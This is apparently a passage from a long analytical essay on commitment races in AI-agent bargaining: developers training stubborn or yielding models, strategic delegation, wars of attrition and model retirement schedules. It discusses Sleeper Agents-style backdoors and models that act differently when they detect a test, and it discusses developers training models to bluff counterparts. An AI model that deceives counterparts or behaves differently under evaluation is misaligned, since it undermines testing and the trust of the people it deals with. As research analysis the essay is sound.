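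Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside a model, could in principle show more directly than behaviour does whether information about the rival's commitments affects A's choice at all. It might also show whether A distinguishes tests from real bargains. However, finding one internal feature that makes a model insist does not rule out another that makes it yield in conditions the researchers never tried. Outsiders usually cannot do this work on a proprietary model because it requires the weights.

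A third-party auditor could have that access without passing it on. The auditor could examine the weights and the deployer's prompt, certify that A refuses to go below 60, and keep confidential how much the user could really afford. This is the nearest modern equivalent of Schelling's enforceable bet with a third party. As with other audits, the developer may be paying the auditor, may publish only favourable results, or may change the model afterwards. B would need proof that the certificate covers A's current version and prompt.

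### What Anthropic and OpenAI have published

A developer can also publish a specification of how its models should behave. Rivals can read it to learn what the developer intends, which may differ from what training achieved. A specification is also easy to write, so a company could announce that its model never pays extortion even if it hasn't trained the model to refuse.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 mentions negotiation only as an example of how Claude should be honest and considerate towards another party without representing that party's interests. Anthropic also listed a few things Claude should never do, however persuasive the case for an exception, such as helping to build weapons capable of mass casualties. These prohibitions are close to settled responses announced in advance, but they concern catastrophic harms. Anthropic did not specify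 how much Claude should demand in a bargain or when it should give in to a threat against its user.

The rule on honesty may matter more to a rival than any rule on toughness would. If Claude reliably tells the truth, a seller can believe Claude when it says its user has capped the price at 40, so the cap works as a commitment. The deployer can still exploit this by giving Claude a false limit, which Claude then passes on in good faith.

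The 2025 versions of OpenAI's *Model Spec* are less directly relevant to bargaining. By default, instructions in quoted text or tool output carry no authority. If a counterpart's order to accept a price arrives that way, the model should treat it as information, not as a command. This protects the user against an agent that simply obeys the other side. It doesn't determine how the agent responds to a threat, because an agent that refuses to take orders from a blackmailer may still conclude that paying is the better option.

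A rival that had read both documents would know something about how the models treat the other party, but little about whether the models would insist on 60.

### Looking tougher than one is

A developer may prefer a model that only looks stubborn. Suppose A appears certain to insist but gives way if B insists anyway. A gets 60 if B believes A will insist, and 40 if B doesn't. A genuinely stubborn model gets 60 or 0 in the same two cases, so the bluffer does better when B is unconvinced and no worse otherwise.

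Bluffing makes even genuinely stubborn models less believable. If a fraction g of the models that look stubborn really are, B earns 60(1 − g) on average by insisting against one of them, and 40 by yielding. B should therefore insist if fewer than a third of them are genuine.

Heller and Mohlin (2019) modeled this contest in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*. Earlier theories, including Frank's account of the blushing liar, assumed that people can partly see one another's preferences. Heller and Mohlin let the ability to conceal and detect preferences evolve along with the preferences themselves. Each player has a set of preferences and a level of sophistication, and higher levels reduce fitness more. When two players meet, the more sophisticated one may deceive the other. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences perfectly and can make the victim believe anything about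 what the deceiver will do. Otherwise, both see each other's preferences and play an equilibrium.

Their results depend on what they call the effective cost of deception:

the smallest value of k(n) / q(n, 1) over all levels n above 1

where k(n) is the cost of level n and q(n, 1) is the probability that a player at that level deceives one at the lowest level. In games without coincidental ties among the payoffs, only efficient outcomes can be stable. If players also have some way to punish a cheat, an efficient outcome is stable exactly when a player would gain less than the effective cost of deception by departing from it alone.

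The 60–40 game has such a tie, because the even split and the 60–40 split both add up to 100. Suppose that insisting wastes one point, making the uneven split 60–39. The even split is then the only efficient outcome, and a player who insists while the other yields gains 10 points. If a player gives up 8 points per bargain to be able to deceive, and deception works half the time against unsophisticated players, each success takes 16 points. That is more than the 10 gained, so the even split is stable. It is no longer stable if the player gives up only 3 points per bargain, because each success then takes 6.

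Sophistication takes people effort in every encounter, or time they could have spent learning something else. A developer might pay once to train a model that bluffs well and then run millions of copies, which would push the training cost per bargain towards zero. That would make honest and even bargaining fragile under Heller and Mohlin's condition. Their model may overstate the danger, since successful deceivers in it completely control what their victims believe. It may also understate the danger, since equally sophisticated players in it always read each other correctly, and two AI companies with equally good models might not.

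Rivals can test a model, but it may behave differently when it detects a test. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) deliberately trained language models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training largely failed to remove this behaviour. A bargaining model could similarly hold firm when a negotiation looked artificial and give way when the money looked real. This could happen without anyone intending it, because a model rewarded for firmness only in practice negotiations might learn to be firm only when a negotiation resembles practice.

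Suppose that one model in five is genuinely stubborn, and the rest would yield in a real bargain but insist whenever they recognise a test. If they recognise every test, B should still put the chance that a model that passes is genuine at 20%. If they have a 50% chance of recognising each test, independently of the others, that chance rises to one third after a model insists in one test and to one half after it insists in two. But if the same clue gives every test away, repeating the test adds no information.

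Instead of relying on such clues, B can test A by insisting in a real bargain. If A turns out to be genuine, B gets 0 instead of the 40 it would have got by yielding. If B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is genuine, insisting once gives it 12 on average, 28 less than yielding. But B learns which kind of model it faces and can expect to gain an average of 4 in each later bargain with it. The test is worthwhile only if B expects more than seven further bargains and A's developer doesn't retrain A in the meantime.

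## The game between developers who choose dispositions

A developer that expects rival models to learn its model's disposition will choose that disposition with them in mind, and their developers can do the same. The developers are then playing a game in which each move is a decision about how to train a model. The game is easiest to analyse if each developer chooses once, without seeing the other's choice, and the finished models can read each other's dispositions.

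### The preference selection game

Hadfield and Koh sketch a preference selection game with two stages. First, people choose their AI agents' reward functions, which determine what the agents try to achieve. Then the agents bargain with each other over a surplus. Hadfield and Koh note that someone who delegates a negotiation often wants an agent less desperate for a deal than they are. An employer has limited power to change what a human negotiator wants, but the maker of an AI agent has far more freedom to shape what the agent wants.

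They take this last point from Conitzer's *Designing Preferences, Beliefs, and Identities for Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Economists usually take an agent's preferences as given, but people who build AI systems have to specify them. Conitzer adds that whoever designs the algorithm has a strong form of commitment power and may as well use it. He does not describe the two-stage game himself.

In the 60–40 game, a developer could train A to value a failed negotiation at 45 instead of 0. A then insists whatever B does, because it prefers 60 to 50 if B yields, and 45 to 40 if B insists. B sees this and yields, so A's principal gets 60. But if B's developer trains B the same way, both agents insist and the negotiation fails. Each agent prefers this outcome, which it values at 45, to the 40 it would get by yielding, but both principals get nothing.

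Hadfield and Koh warn that the freedom to shape preferences could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys the surplus, but they do not estimate how likely this is. In their version, the agents bargain for the people who choose the agents' preferences. Putting AI companies in the position of those people adapts the argument and changes the incentives, because a developer does not itself receive the 60 or the 40.

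### Strategic delegation in two markets

In the 1980s the economists John Vickers, Chaim Fershtman and Kenneth Judd, and Steven Sklivas worked out when a firm's owners profit from strategic delegation, which means giving a manager goals that differ from their own. Their theory applies equally well to software. When two competing firms both use the tactic, it can leave both worse off or both better off, depending on the market.

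In one example, two firms, A and B, sell the same product at a price of 100 − Q, where Q is their total output. Each unit costs 40 to make. Each firm has an agent that chooses how much to produce to maximize profit, and each firm may tell its agent that a unit costs only 28. The table gives the firms' actual profits, with A's first.

| | B's agent knows the true cost | B's agent believes 28 |
|---|---|---|
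| **A's agent knows the true cost** | 400, 400 | 256, 448 |
| **A's agent believes 28** | 448, 256 | 288, 288 |

If neither firm misleads its agent, each produces 20 units and the price is 60. If only A misleads its agent, that agent produces 28 units, and B's agent cuts back to 16 because A's extra output makes the product less profitable. The price is 56, and A earns a profit of 16 on each of its 28 units, for a total of 448. If both firms mislead their agents, each agent produces 24 units, the price drops to 52, and each firm earns 288.

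Each firm earns more by giving its agent a false cost, whatever the other firm does, so both do it and both end up worse off than if neither had. Their customers benefit from the lower price. If B tells its agent that a unit costs x, A does best to give its own agent a cost of (140 − x)/4, and 28 is the only figure that is the best reply to itself. An owner with a human manager could get the same effect without misstating costs, by basing the manager's bonus 70% on profit and 30% on revenue. The manager would then count only 70% of the costs, or 28 out of every 40.

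Now suppose the firms sell slightly different products and compete on price. Each sells 100 − 2p + r units, where p is its own price and r is its rival's, and each unit costs 20 to make. An agent that believes the cost is c charges (100 + r + 2c)/4. If both agents believe the true cost, they charge 46.67 and each firm earns 1,422. In the equilibrium of the game between developers, both agents believe the cost is 23.64, which is higher than the true cost.

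| | B's agent knows the true cost | B's agent believes 23.64 |
|---|---|---|
| **A's agent knows the true cost** | 1,422, 1,422 | 1,474, 1,429 |
| **A's agent believes 23.64** | 1,429, 1,474 | 1,481, 1,481 |

Each firm again earns more by misleading its agent, whatever its rival does, but this time both firms gain. When A's agent raises its price, B's agent can raise its own without losing many customers, and that helps A. If both firms use the false cost, prices rise to 49.09 and profits to 1,481, which leaves customers worse off.

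Whether a firm gains by making its agent more aggressive or milder depends on how the rival's agent reacts. In the first market, each extra unit that A produces leads B's agent to produce half a unit less, so each firm makes its agent more aggressive, and both end up worse off. In the second, each point that A adds to its price leads B's agent to add a quarter of a point, so both firms choose milder agents and gain.

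### When developers choose between insisting and yielding

Demands in a bargain work like quantities when firms compete on output, because the best reply to a rival that insists on more is to accept less. Developers in games like the 60–40 game are therefore tempted to make their agents more aggressive.

If two developers must each train a model either to insist or to yield, and neither can see the other's choice, they face the original game again. Each prefers the equilibrium in which its own model insists and the other's yields, but they cannot tell from the game which developer's preferred equilibrium will occur.

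In the third equilibrium, neither company can predict the other's choice. If the rival's model insists with probability p, a model that insists earns 60(1 − p) on average, and a model that yields earns 50(1 − p) + 40p. These are equal when p is 0.2. Both models then yield 64% of the time, exactly one insists 32% of the time, and they clash 4% of the time. The equilibrium can describe companies that don't choose at random, as long as each thinks there is a one in five chance that the other has trained a model that insists.

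The failure rate rises above 4% if the alternative to a stubborn model is one that reasons freely. A free reasoner yields to a rival it sees is stubborn, but two free reasoners play the game themselves and average 48 each. A stubborn model still earns 60(1 − p), while a free reasoner earns 40p + 48(1 − p). The two payoffs are equal when p is 3/13, or about 23%. Negotiations then fail 7.7% of the time, and each side averages 46.2. If neither developer could train stubbornness, negotiations would fail only 4% of the time and each side would average 48. The option to choose dispositions therefore leaves both sides slightly worse off, even though each developer uses it to gain an advantage.

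### One choice for every copy

A developer's choice can affect every copy of its model at once, whereas a human negotiator's stubbornness affects only that person's deals. Suppose models from two developers meet in 10,000 separate negotiations, and each insists with probability 0.2. Each model could choose at random in every negotiation, or each developer could make one random choice for all of them when it trains its model.

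| | Fresh draw in each negotiation | One draw per developer |
|---|---|---|
| **Average number of failures** | 400 | 400 |
| **Chance of no failures** | practically zero | 96% |
| **Chance that all 10,000 fail** | practically zero | 4% |

With fresh draws, the number of failures will nearly always be between 340 and 460, whereas a single draw per developer will produce either none or 10,000. The average loss is the same, but isolated failures are easier to cope with. A factory that cannot agree terms with one supplier can go to another, unless every supplier's agent runs the same model and has refused for the same reason. A single draw also makes the lopsided outcomes occur together, with a 16% chance that one particular developer's users receive 40 in every one of these deals.

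In *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence*, Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) note that models of mixed human and AI populations typically treat artificial agents as independent, although one company may own many of them. They suggest modelling interactions between individual agents and between organisations at the same time. In the example above, a model that treated copies as independent would give the correct average but fail to capture the risk of a general breakdown.

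When copies of one model meet each other, a single draw also lowers each side's average from 48 to 40, because both copies insist or both yield, and so they clash 20% of the time instead of 4%. Conitzer gives a similar case in which two self-driving cars of the same make approach each other and can drive aggressively or defensively. Aggressive driving is better for each car whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both drove defensively. Because the cars run the same algorithm, both will act the same way, so their manufacturer can make them both defensive.

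### A developer with users on both sides

An AI company gains nothing from making its model bargain hard when the model acts for both the buyer and the seller. If the two are dividing 100, and the model insists on 60 for the seller and yields for the buyer, the company has moved 10 from one customer to another, compared with an equal split. If the model insists on 60 for both, they both get nothing.

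Most developers will have users on both sides of some bargains and on one side of others. Suppose a developer wants the best average result for its users, who bargain with a random sample of the market, and a share m of that market uses its model. If all other models yield, a model that insists earns its users 60(1 − m) on average, since they get nothing when they meet each other. A model that yields earns them 50, so insisting is better only if m is below one sixth. If the other models insist, yielding is better at any market share. A developer with more than a sixth of the market therefore has no reason to train a model that always insists, whatever its competitors do.

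This calculation suggests that small companies would be the most tempted to train their models to insist. A developer with 5% of the market that did this would earn its users 57 on average. That could attract more users, but the advantage would shrink as they arrived.

One user's choice of model does not change how the model behaves, so an individual user compares the stubborn model's average, 60(1 − m), with the 50 − 10m that a yielding model would earn in the same market. The stubborn model is the better choice until its share, m, reaches one fifth. At a share of 18%, its users average 49.2 and everyone else averages 48.2, so each user is right to prefer it, but all of them would get 50 if the developer retrained it to yield.

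The argument fails if the model can recognise its own copies, because it could then yield to them and insist against everyone else. Its developer would then have a reason to make it tough at any market share below 100%. The argument also assumes that the developer cares how well its users do in their bargains. A company that charges for usage may care mainly about how many people choose its model, and then the users' comparison matters more than the company's.

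Deployers are usually on only one side of a negotiation. For example, the company Pactum supplies AI agents that negotiate with vendors for Walmart, according to *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*. Walmart has no obvious reason to care how well the vendors do, as long as they keep selling to it. But a tough agent may get less cooperation when the counterpart is human. People tend to cooperate less with machines than with other people, and the same paper reports that language-model agents overcame this gap when they acted fairly but not when they acted selfishly or altruistically.

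### Users who mislead their own agents

A developer that trains a mild model does not necessarily determine how its users will bargain, because they can try to make the agent tougher. *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) analyses this as a "meta-game" between users. Each user reports private information, such as a production cost, to an agent. The agents then play a game many times and learn from the results. They minimise regret, which means that in the long run no single fixed action would have done noticeably better against the others' actual play.

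A user can gain by reporting something false to their own agent, even though the agent optimises for whatever they report. The agent takes the other agents' play as given, much as the textbook policy gradient leaves out an opponent's reaction. The user, however, can anticipate that the other agents will learn to respond to this agent, and can choose a false report that exploits those responses.

One of Kolumbus and Nisan's examples is the quantity market described above on a different scale, and it has the same result. They prove that in two-firm markets of this type, honesty is an equilibrium only if one firm would produce nothing anyway or neither has any production costs. In some markets, a firm with lower costs can understate them enough to drive its rival out, which leaves it better off than if both had been honest.

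When both users mislead their agents, they sometimes do better than if they had been honest, and sometimes just as well. In one small game, one player has an action that is best whatever the other does, so an honestly instructed agent learns to play it and gets a payoff of 2. If both users misreport, this player gets nearly 3, and the other also gains. In a variant of matching pennies, one player wants the two choices to match and the other wants them to differ. Each user gains by misreporting if the other is honest, but when both misreport as well as they can, they get exactly what they would have got by being honest.

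These theorems are about simple learning algorithms, and a language model that reasons about its opponent may leave its user less to exploit. *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?* (Dube, 2026) gives a condition that does not depend on how the agent learns. By misdescribing what they want, a user can gain at most the difference between the best result any description could produce and the result of an honest one. Honesty is therefore optimal only if an honest description already leads the agent to the best action its user could have steered it to.

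A developer's restriction on the agent can break this condition. In Dube's example, an agent can bid at most 40% of the value its user reports, although the best bid is half the true value. A user who values an item at 100 wants to bid 50, so they report a value of 125. Dube placed a similar cap on models from five providers and found that, with all of them, users who reported honestly gained less than they could have.

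The same could happen to a developer that tried to prevent clashes by making its model accommodating. If the model tends to settle for 10 less than its user asks for, a user who wants 60 will ask for 70. The developer's choice holds only if no instruction can make the model insist, but a model like that would be useless to someone with a good reason to hold out. Similarly, businesses in Liang and Xu's experiments earned more when they gave their agents a well-chosen false cost of delay. Deployers and users can therefore play the preference selection game again through their prompts, after developers have played it through training.

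### Separating control from cooperation

When agents act for people, an agent may fail to do what its principal wants, which *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) calls a problem of control. The agents may also do exactly what their principals want and still produce a bad result together, which the paper calls a problem of cooperation.

In their example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway, worth 6, and a coastal road, worth 2. Congestion reduces each car's payoff by 3 if both take the motorway and by 2 if both take the coastal road. The motorway is better for each car whatever the other does, so both take it and each gets 3. If they had taken different roads, they would have averaged 4. Both cars have chosen well by their own standards, and better driving software would not improve the result.

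Sourbut and colleagues divide each problem further into alignment, meaning how similar the parties' preferences are, and capability, meaning how well they pursue those preferences. An individual agent's alignment score compares its payoffs with its principal's after rescaling both, and runs from 1 for identical preferences to 0 for opposite ones. Its capability score is the fraction of the attainable payoff that it gets, given what the others do. In the 60–40 game, an agent whose rival insists can get anything from 0 to 40. If it yields half the time, it averages 20, so its capability is 0.5.

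They prove that even when every agent scores a perfect 1 on both measures, the principals can fall arbitrarily far short of the best result available to them. Better control does not solve the problem of two stubborn bargainers, because if both principals want their agents to insist, more obedient agents will be more likely to clash.

In strategic delegation, a principal may choose imperfect control on purpose. The firm that told its agent that a unit cost 28 made the agent less aligned with the firm's interests, and earned 448 instead of 400 as a result. Sourbut and colleagues do not focus on how principals respond to each other's choice of agents. Their measures can help diagnose a failed bargain, but do not predict which agents the principals would choose.

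### People who set an agent's behaviour in advance

So far, everyone in these games has pursued their own payoff. Several experiments have tested whether real people choose differently when they must decide in advance how an agent will behave.

In *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* (2022), Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues gave each member of a six-person group 40 units of money. In each of ten rounds, a player could put 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pot. If the pot reached 120 units, everyone kept what they had left. If it didn't, there was a 90% chance they would all lose it. Some people played directly, some chose one of five ready-made agents to play for them, and some programmed an agent by setting how much it would contribute in response to the rest of the group.

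| | Groups | Reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| **People played directly** | 12 | 66.7% |
| **People chose a ready-made agent** | 15 | 86.7% |
| **People programmed an agent** | 8 | 87.5% |
| **Three people played with three agents** | 16 | 68.8% |

Many of the programmed agents made up for others' low contributions, so a person could gain by programming an agent that gave nothing. Only 8.3% of the people who programmed an agent did this. Fernández Domingos and colleagues suggest that delegation works as a commitment device, because people who delegate cannot abandon their plan halfway through or react to feeling betrayed.

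The samples are small, however. With both kinds of delegation combined, 20 of 23 groups succeeded, compared with 8 of 12 when people played directly. By Fisher's exact test, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in five. The direct-play groups came from an earlier experiment. The participants were mostly university students, and the pandemic kept the researchers from running more sessions, as Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2021) explained in *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas*, the preprint of the same study.

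Celso de Melo and colleagues had found that people cooperated more in a social dilemma when they programmed a machine to act for them, and that they treated others more fairly when acting through machines. Fernández Domingos and colleagues report that de Melo's group got the same results when people wrote down in advance what they would do in each situation. Deciding in advance may therefore be the cause, whether or not a machine is involved. If so, the finding could apply to developers, who also decide before the bargaining starts.

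*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, with 460 people in 115 groups of four. A group that missed the target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. Some groups had three contribution sizes to choose from in each round, and others had five. After the first game, the researchers announced an unexpected second game and let people reprogram their agents before it began.

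People with agents again contributed in more of the rounds, but their groups did not succeed more often. In the first game, 42 of the 71 groups with agents reached the target (59%), compared with 37 of the 44 groups that played directly (84%). With three sizes of contribution the difference was not statistically significant, but with five the groups with agents did significantly worse. Their totals varied widely, so some groups contributed more than they needed to while others fell short. With three sizes, the totals averaged 92 in the first game. People who played directly could adjust their contributions as the target approached, whereas an agent could adjust only in the ways its owner had planned.

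The groups with agents recovered better from failure than the groups that played directly. Their members contributed more in the second game if they had failed in the first, whereas groups that played directly were less likely to succeed in the second game if they had failed in the first. Being able to retrain an agent between games seems to have offset some of the harm from fixing its behaviour in advance.

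Neither experiment is much like the 60–40 game. Players who fill a common pot all want it to reach the target, so a generous agent helps its owner, whereas in the 60–40 game it gives away part of its owner's share. Fernández Domingos and colleagues cite three studies of negotiation and trading in which people designed agents that were more selfish than people usually are in direct dealings. Han and colleagues still list the effect of delegation on cooperation as an open question. The negotiation studies are closer to bargaining, and they give little reason to expect that people who choose an agent's demands in advance will choose modest ones.

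## When the race moves to developers and when it ends

Suppose training fixes how agents bargain and developers care about their users' results. Whether developers race each other then depends on whether they can find out how a rival's model will bargain and whether they can change their own models afterwards. The table shows the four combinations for the 60–40 game, reconstructed from its payoffs.

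| | Nobody can change the disposition | Developers can retrain |
|---|---|---|
| **Rivals cannot see it** | No race, but models clash by chance | No race at first, but results gradually reveal the disposition |
| **Rivals can see it** | A race: 60 for the first developer, 40 for the second | No commitment outlasts the next training run |

When developers can neither see nor change the dispositions, releasing a model early brings no advantage, because the rival has nothing to react to. Stubborn models still clash by accident, in 4% of pairings in the mixed equilibrium, and a pair that clashes keeps getting 0 for as long as both models stay in use.

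When rivals can see a disposition that nobody can change (or see it often enough to pass the two-thirds threshold), developers race to release first. Suppose that hurrying a release skips some testing and so lowers its developer's payoff by 8 per bargain. If neither developer hurries, each is equally likely to be first and averages 50. If only one hurries, it gets 60 − 8, or 52, and the other gets 40. If both hurry, each averages 50 − 8, or 42. Each does better by hurrying whatever the other does, so both hurry and average 42 instead of 50. Kokotajlo's worry that agents will commit sooner than is wise applies here to companies.

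Training also takes months, so two developers who train stubborn models at the same time may not see each other's choices until both have finished, in which case both sides get 0. The same thing happened to Schelling's bargainers when their binding letters crossed in the post.

If developers cannot inspect each other's models but can retrain their own, they can learn from results. A developer whose model keeps getting nothing against one rival's model can guess that model's disposition. This takes longer if the developer doesn't see its customers' deals or can't tell which model the other side was using. Once it has worked out the disposition, the two developers are in the same position as if they could have seen each other's dispositions from the start.

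### A war of attrition between developers

If both models insist and either developer can retrain, the clash becomes a war of attrition, in which each side loses something by continuing and wins if the other gives up first. The payoffs determine how long it lasts.

Suppose the two models meet at a steady rate, so that each side earns 0 a month while both insist. A developer concedes by retraining its model to yield. From then on, its side earns 40 a month and the other side earns 60. Both developers discount future income at a rate r per month, so 40 a month forever is worth 40/r today.

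A developer can concede now or a moment later. Waiting for a short time dt costs it 40 dt, the income it would have had by conceding. If the rival concedes at a rate λ, there is a probability λ dt that it gives up in that time, which leaves the developer with 60 a month instead of 40. That improvement is worth 20/r. The developer is indifferent between waiting and conceding when

λ × 20/r = 40, so λ = 2r

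The developer would prefer to wait if the rival conceded at a rate above 2r, and to concede at once if the rate were below 2r. In the equilibrium where both behave alike, each therefore concedes at a rate of exactly 2r.

At a discount rate of 5% a month, each developer concedes at a rate of 10% a month. The combined rate is 20%, so the first concession comes after five months on average. The clash has a 30% chance of lasting more than six months and a 9% chance of lasting more than a year.

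On average, neither developer gains from the fight. Each is indifferent between fighting and conceding, so it expects 40/r, the same as if it had yielded at once. An even split from the start would have given each side 50/r, so the fight destroys a fifth of the total value. More patient developers lose the same fraction but fight for longer. At a discount rate of 1% a month, the first concession takes 25 months on average.

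Making the clash less destructive does not help either when developers can retrain their models. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), proposes the milder rule described earlier, under which two models that both demand 60 keep 20 each. This helps if the models can never change their demands, which is the case the post covers. But if developers can retrain them, each side gives up only 20 a month by waiting, instead of 40, so each concedes at a rate of r instead of 2r. The average clash then lasts ten months instead of five, and each side still expects only 40/r.

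Oddly, the less patient developer is more likely to win in this equilibrium. Each developer has to concede at a rate that keeps its rival indifferent between conceding and holding out, and that rate depends on the rival's patience. If A discounts at 5% a month and B at 10%, A concedes at 20% a month and B at only 10%, so B wins two times in three. Real companies may not behave like this. There are also equilibria in which one developer never concedes and the other gives in immediately, so nothing is wasted. Each developer would like to be the one expected never to concede.

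That gives a developer a reason to seem unable to retrain. Suppose each developer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the other cannot retrain. The longer a clash lasts, the higher each puts that chance, because a developer that could concede would probably have done so already. With a discount rate of 5% a month, every developer that can concede does so within about 23 months. There is a 1% chance that neither can, in which case the clash never ends.

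A developer that has trained its model to yield can later train it to insist again, so a concession is no more permanent than a commitment. The calculation assumes that the developer won't retrain its model this way. Starting another fight would be worthwhile only if the developer expected its rival to give way this time.

### How long a disposition has to last

A disposition doesn't have to last forever to work as a commitment. It only has to outlast the rival's willingness to wait. Suppose A's developer cannot change a stubborn model for T months. B can take 40 a month now, or hold out for nothing until A's next version arrives, in the hope that A's developer will have given up. Even if holding out were certain to work, B would be exchanging 40 a month now for 60 a month later. This is worthwhile only if

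60e^(−rT) > 40

At 5% a month, T has to be less than about eight months. At 1% a month the limit is about 40 months.

If B isn't certain that holding out will work, it should be willing to wait less time. Six months before the stubborn model is replaced, B should hold out only if doing so has at least a 70% chance of making the next version yield when it would otherwise insist. Two months before, a 21% chance is enough. A stubborn model therefore becomes a weaker commitment as its replacement approaches.

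### How long models actually last

OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, the date of its announcement, *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026). In September, Business Today's *OpenAI to retire GPT 5.5 from ChatGPT, Work and Codex* reported that the model would leave all three products on 14 October. OpenAI removed it that day, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), which collects the company's announcements. GPT-5.5 had been available in ChatGPT for 174 days.

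It remained available through OpenAI's API, which businesses use to build models into their own software. On 1 December it still had no API shutdown date, according to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026). This matters for bargaining because a company's purchasing agent is more likely to use the API than the ChatGPT app.

The table gives lifetimes for several models, calculated from release dates or from the version dates in the models' names. The API dates come from OpenAI and from Anthropic's *Model deprecations*.

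| Model and product | Start | End | Lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1, ChatGPT** | November 2025 | March 2026 | 4 months |
| **GPT-5.6 Sol, ChatGPT** | July 2026 | December 2026 (planned) | 5½ months |
| **GPT-5.5, ChatGPT** | April 2026 | October 2026 | just under 6 months |
| **Claude Opus 4.1, API** | August 2025 | August 2026 | 12 months |
| **Claude Opus 4, API** | May 2025 | June 2026 | 13 months |
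| **GPT-5, API** | August 2025 | December 2026 (planned) | 16 months |
| **Claude Opus 3, API** | February 2024 | January 2026 | 22 months |
| **GPT-4o mini, API** | July 2024 | January 2027 (planned) | 30 months |

At a discount rate of 5% a month, a rival would find it worthwhile to wait out any of the three recent ChatGPT models but none of the API models, at least if it started on the day of release. At 1% a month, it would be worthwhile to wait out any of the eight. A stubborn model on an API therefore works as a commitment only against rivals that are at least somewhat impatient.

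Developers also announce in advance when they will retire a model. OpenAI gives at least six months' notice before it shuts down a generally available model on its API, and Anthropic gives at least 60 days. The notice helps customers prepare, but a rival also learns from it when holding out will become worthwhile. But notice periods also make it harder for a developer to withdraw a stubborn model suddenly, which strengthens the commitment earlier in the model's life. OpenAI makes exceptions for safety and legal compliance, and some customers may be able to pay for access after the shutdown date.

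The companies retire models mainly because of computing costs. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT-5.6 fans mourn model's demise as OpenAI confirms retirement date* (2026), OpenAI said it would generally retire models two generations back to free computing capacity. Some users were upset, and one said they would cancel their subscription. A developer that wanted to drop a stubborn model because it kept losing deals might face similar complaints from people who liked it for other reasons.

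### Changes before and after retirement

A developer can change a model's behaviour without retiring it. OpenAI revised the style of GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May 2026, five weeks after GPT-5.5 came out, according to its *Model Release Notes*. In October it made GPT-6's answers in ChatGPT shorter and less flattering for free users. Neither change concerned bargaining, but training for other purposes can alter how a model negotiates, as the maths training did in *Loyal Agents*.

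A user's agent can also change when its provider moves it to another model. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT users who had selected "Latest" moved to GPT-6 automatically, while those who had chosen GPT-5.6 Sol by name stayed with it. TecAdmin's *AI Model Retirements 2026–2027* (2026) reported that Google planned to redirect requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to a newer model from 1 December. A rival that had studied Gemini 2.5 Pro might then negotiate with an agent that was still set to use it but was running the newer model.

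Deployers, too, have limited control over how long a trained disposition lasts. When OpenAI shuts down a base model, it also shuts down the fine-tuned models built on it. OpenAI is also closing self-serve fine-tuning and will stop accepting new jobs from existing customers on 6 January 2027. A business that wants a stubborn agent on that platform will have to rely more on its prompt, which it can rewrite in a minute. A commitment may last only as long as the prompt if the prompt can override the trained response.

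A disposition can also outlast the model if the developer trains the next version to bargain the same way. Rivals can't be sure of this, since cooperation roughly doubled between GPT-5.3 and GPT-5.4. A retired model can also return. Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, and hopes eventually to make past models available again. But the possibility of a return gives rivals little reason to yield to a model now.

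### Open weights cannot be recalled

A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up the power to retire it, because people who have downloaded copies can keep running them. If the model always demands 60, the developer cannot make those copies accept less. It can only release a new model that demands less and hope that people switch.

Rivals can also inspect open weights directly, so open-weight models are the closest current releases to a disposition that everyone can see and the developer cannot change. The incentive to release first is therefore strong. A developer that expected its competitors to adapt might publish a stubborn model because it could not take the model back.

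However, anyone with a copy of the weights can modify them. A business that keeps losing deals because its open model won't yield can fine-tune the model, change its prompt or switch to another model. Schelling's buyer made his bet hard to undo by betting with many people, whereas each deployer of an open model can undo the commitment alone. Open weights therefore bind the developer more firmly than the agents in use. They work as a commitment mainly if deployers leave the model unchanged, perhaps because changing it would cost more than the lost deals.

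### Reasons to think developers inherit the race

The argument that the race moves to developers begins with the public release. Competitors know when a model was released, and anyone can test it. If a stubborn model then stays in use for a year or more, competitors with impatient customers may do better to train their own models to yield. The first developer then gains an advantage without any agent having to decide to commit.

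*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* makes a similar argument, but about superintelligent agents and their creators. The post describes an agent so simple that it makes one demand and cannot negotiate, like a rock with an ultimatum attached. It argues that such an agent either is too stupid to have any power or was made by someone more intelligent, in which case the real bargain is with its maker. A commenter adds that refusing the rock's offer punishes the earlier decision to create it. People who are thinking of making another rock can learn from that refusal, even though the rock itself cannot.

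If this is right, a developer that trains its model to refuse stubborn counterparts is bargaining with those counterparts' developers. Refusing costs the model's users money today, but it may discourage other companies from training stubborn models.

The post's author later found a problem with the idea that committed agents would reach fair settlements. An agent might refuse to yield to rocks in general but make an exception for any that became rocks before realising the exception would exist, since yielding to them doesn't encourage others to become rocks on purpose. An agent that commits without knowing that this is a winning strategy would then win, and the race may return.

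The equivalent among developers is a model that is stubborn by accident. Refusing to deal with it deters nobody, since no developer chose the behaviour. Suppose a company cannot tell accidental stubbornness from deliberate, and that refusing would deter every deliberate case, leading to an even split. If a fraction d of stubborn models are deliberate, refusing earns 50d on average and yielding earns 40, so refusing is better only if more than four fifths are deliberate. The bargaining habits of current models often seem to be by-products of other training, so yielding to them would probably be better.

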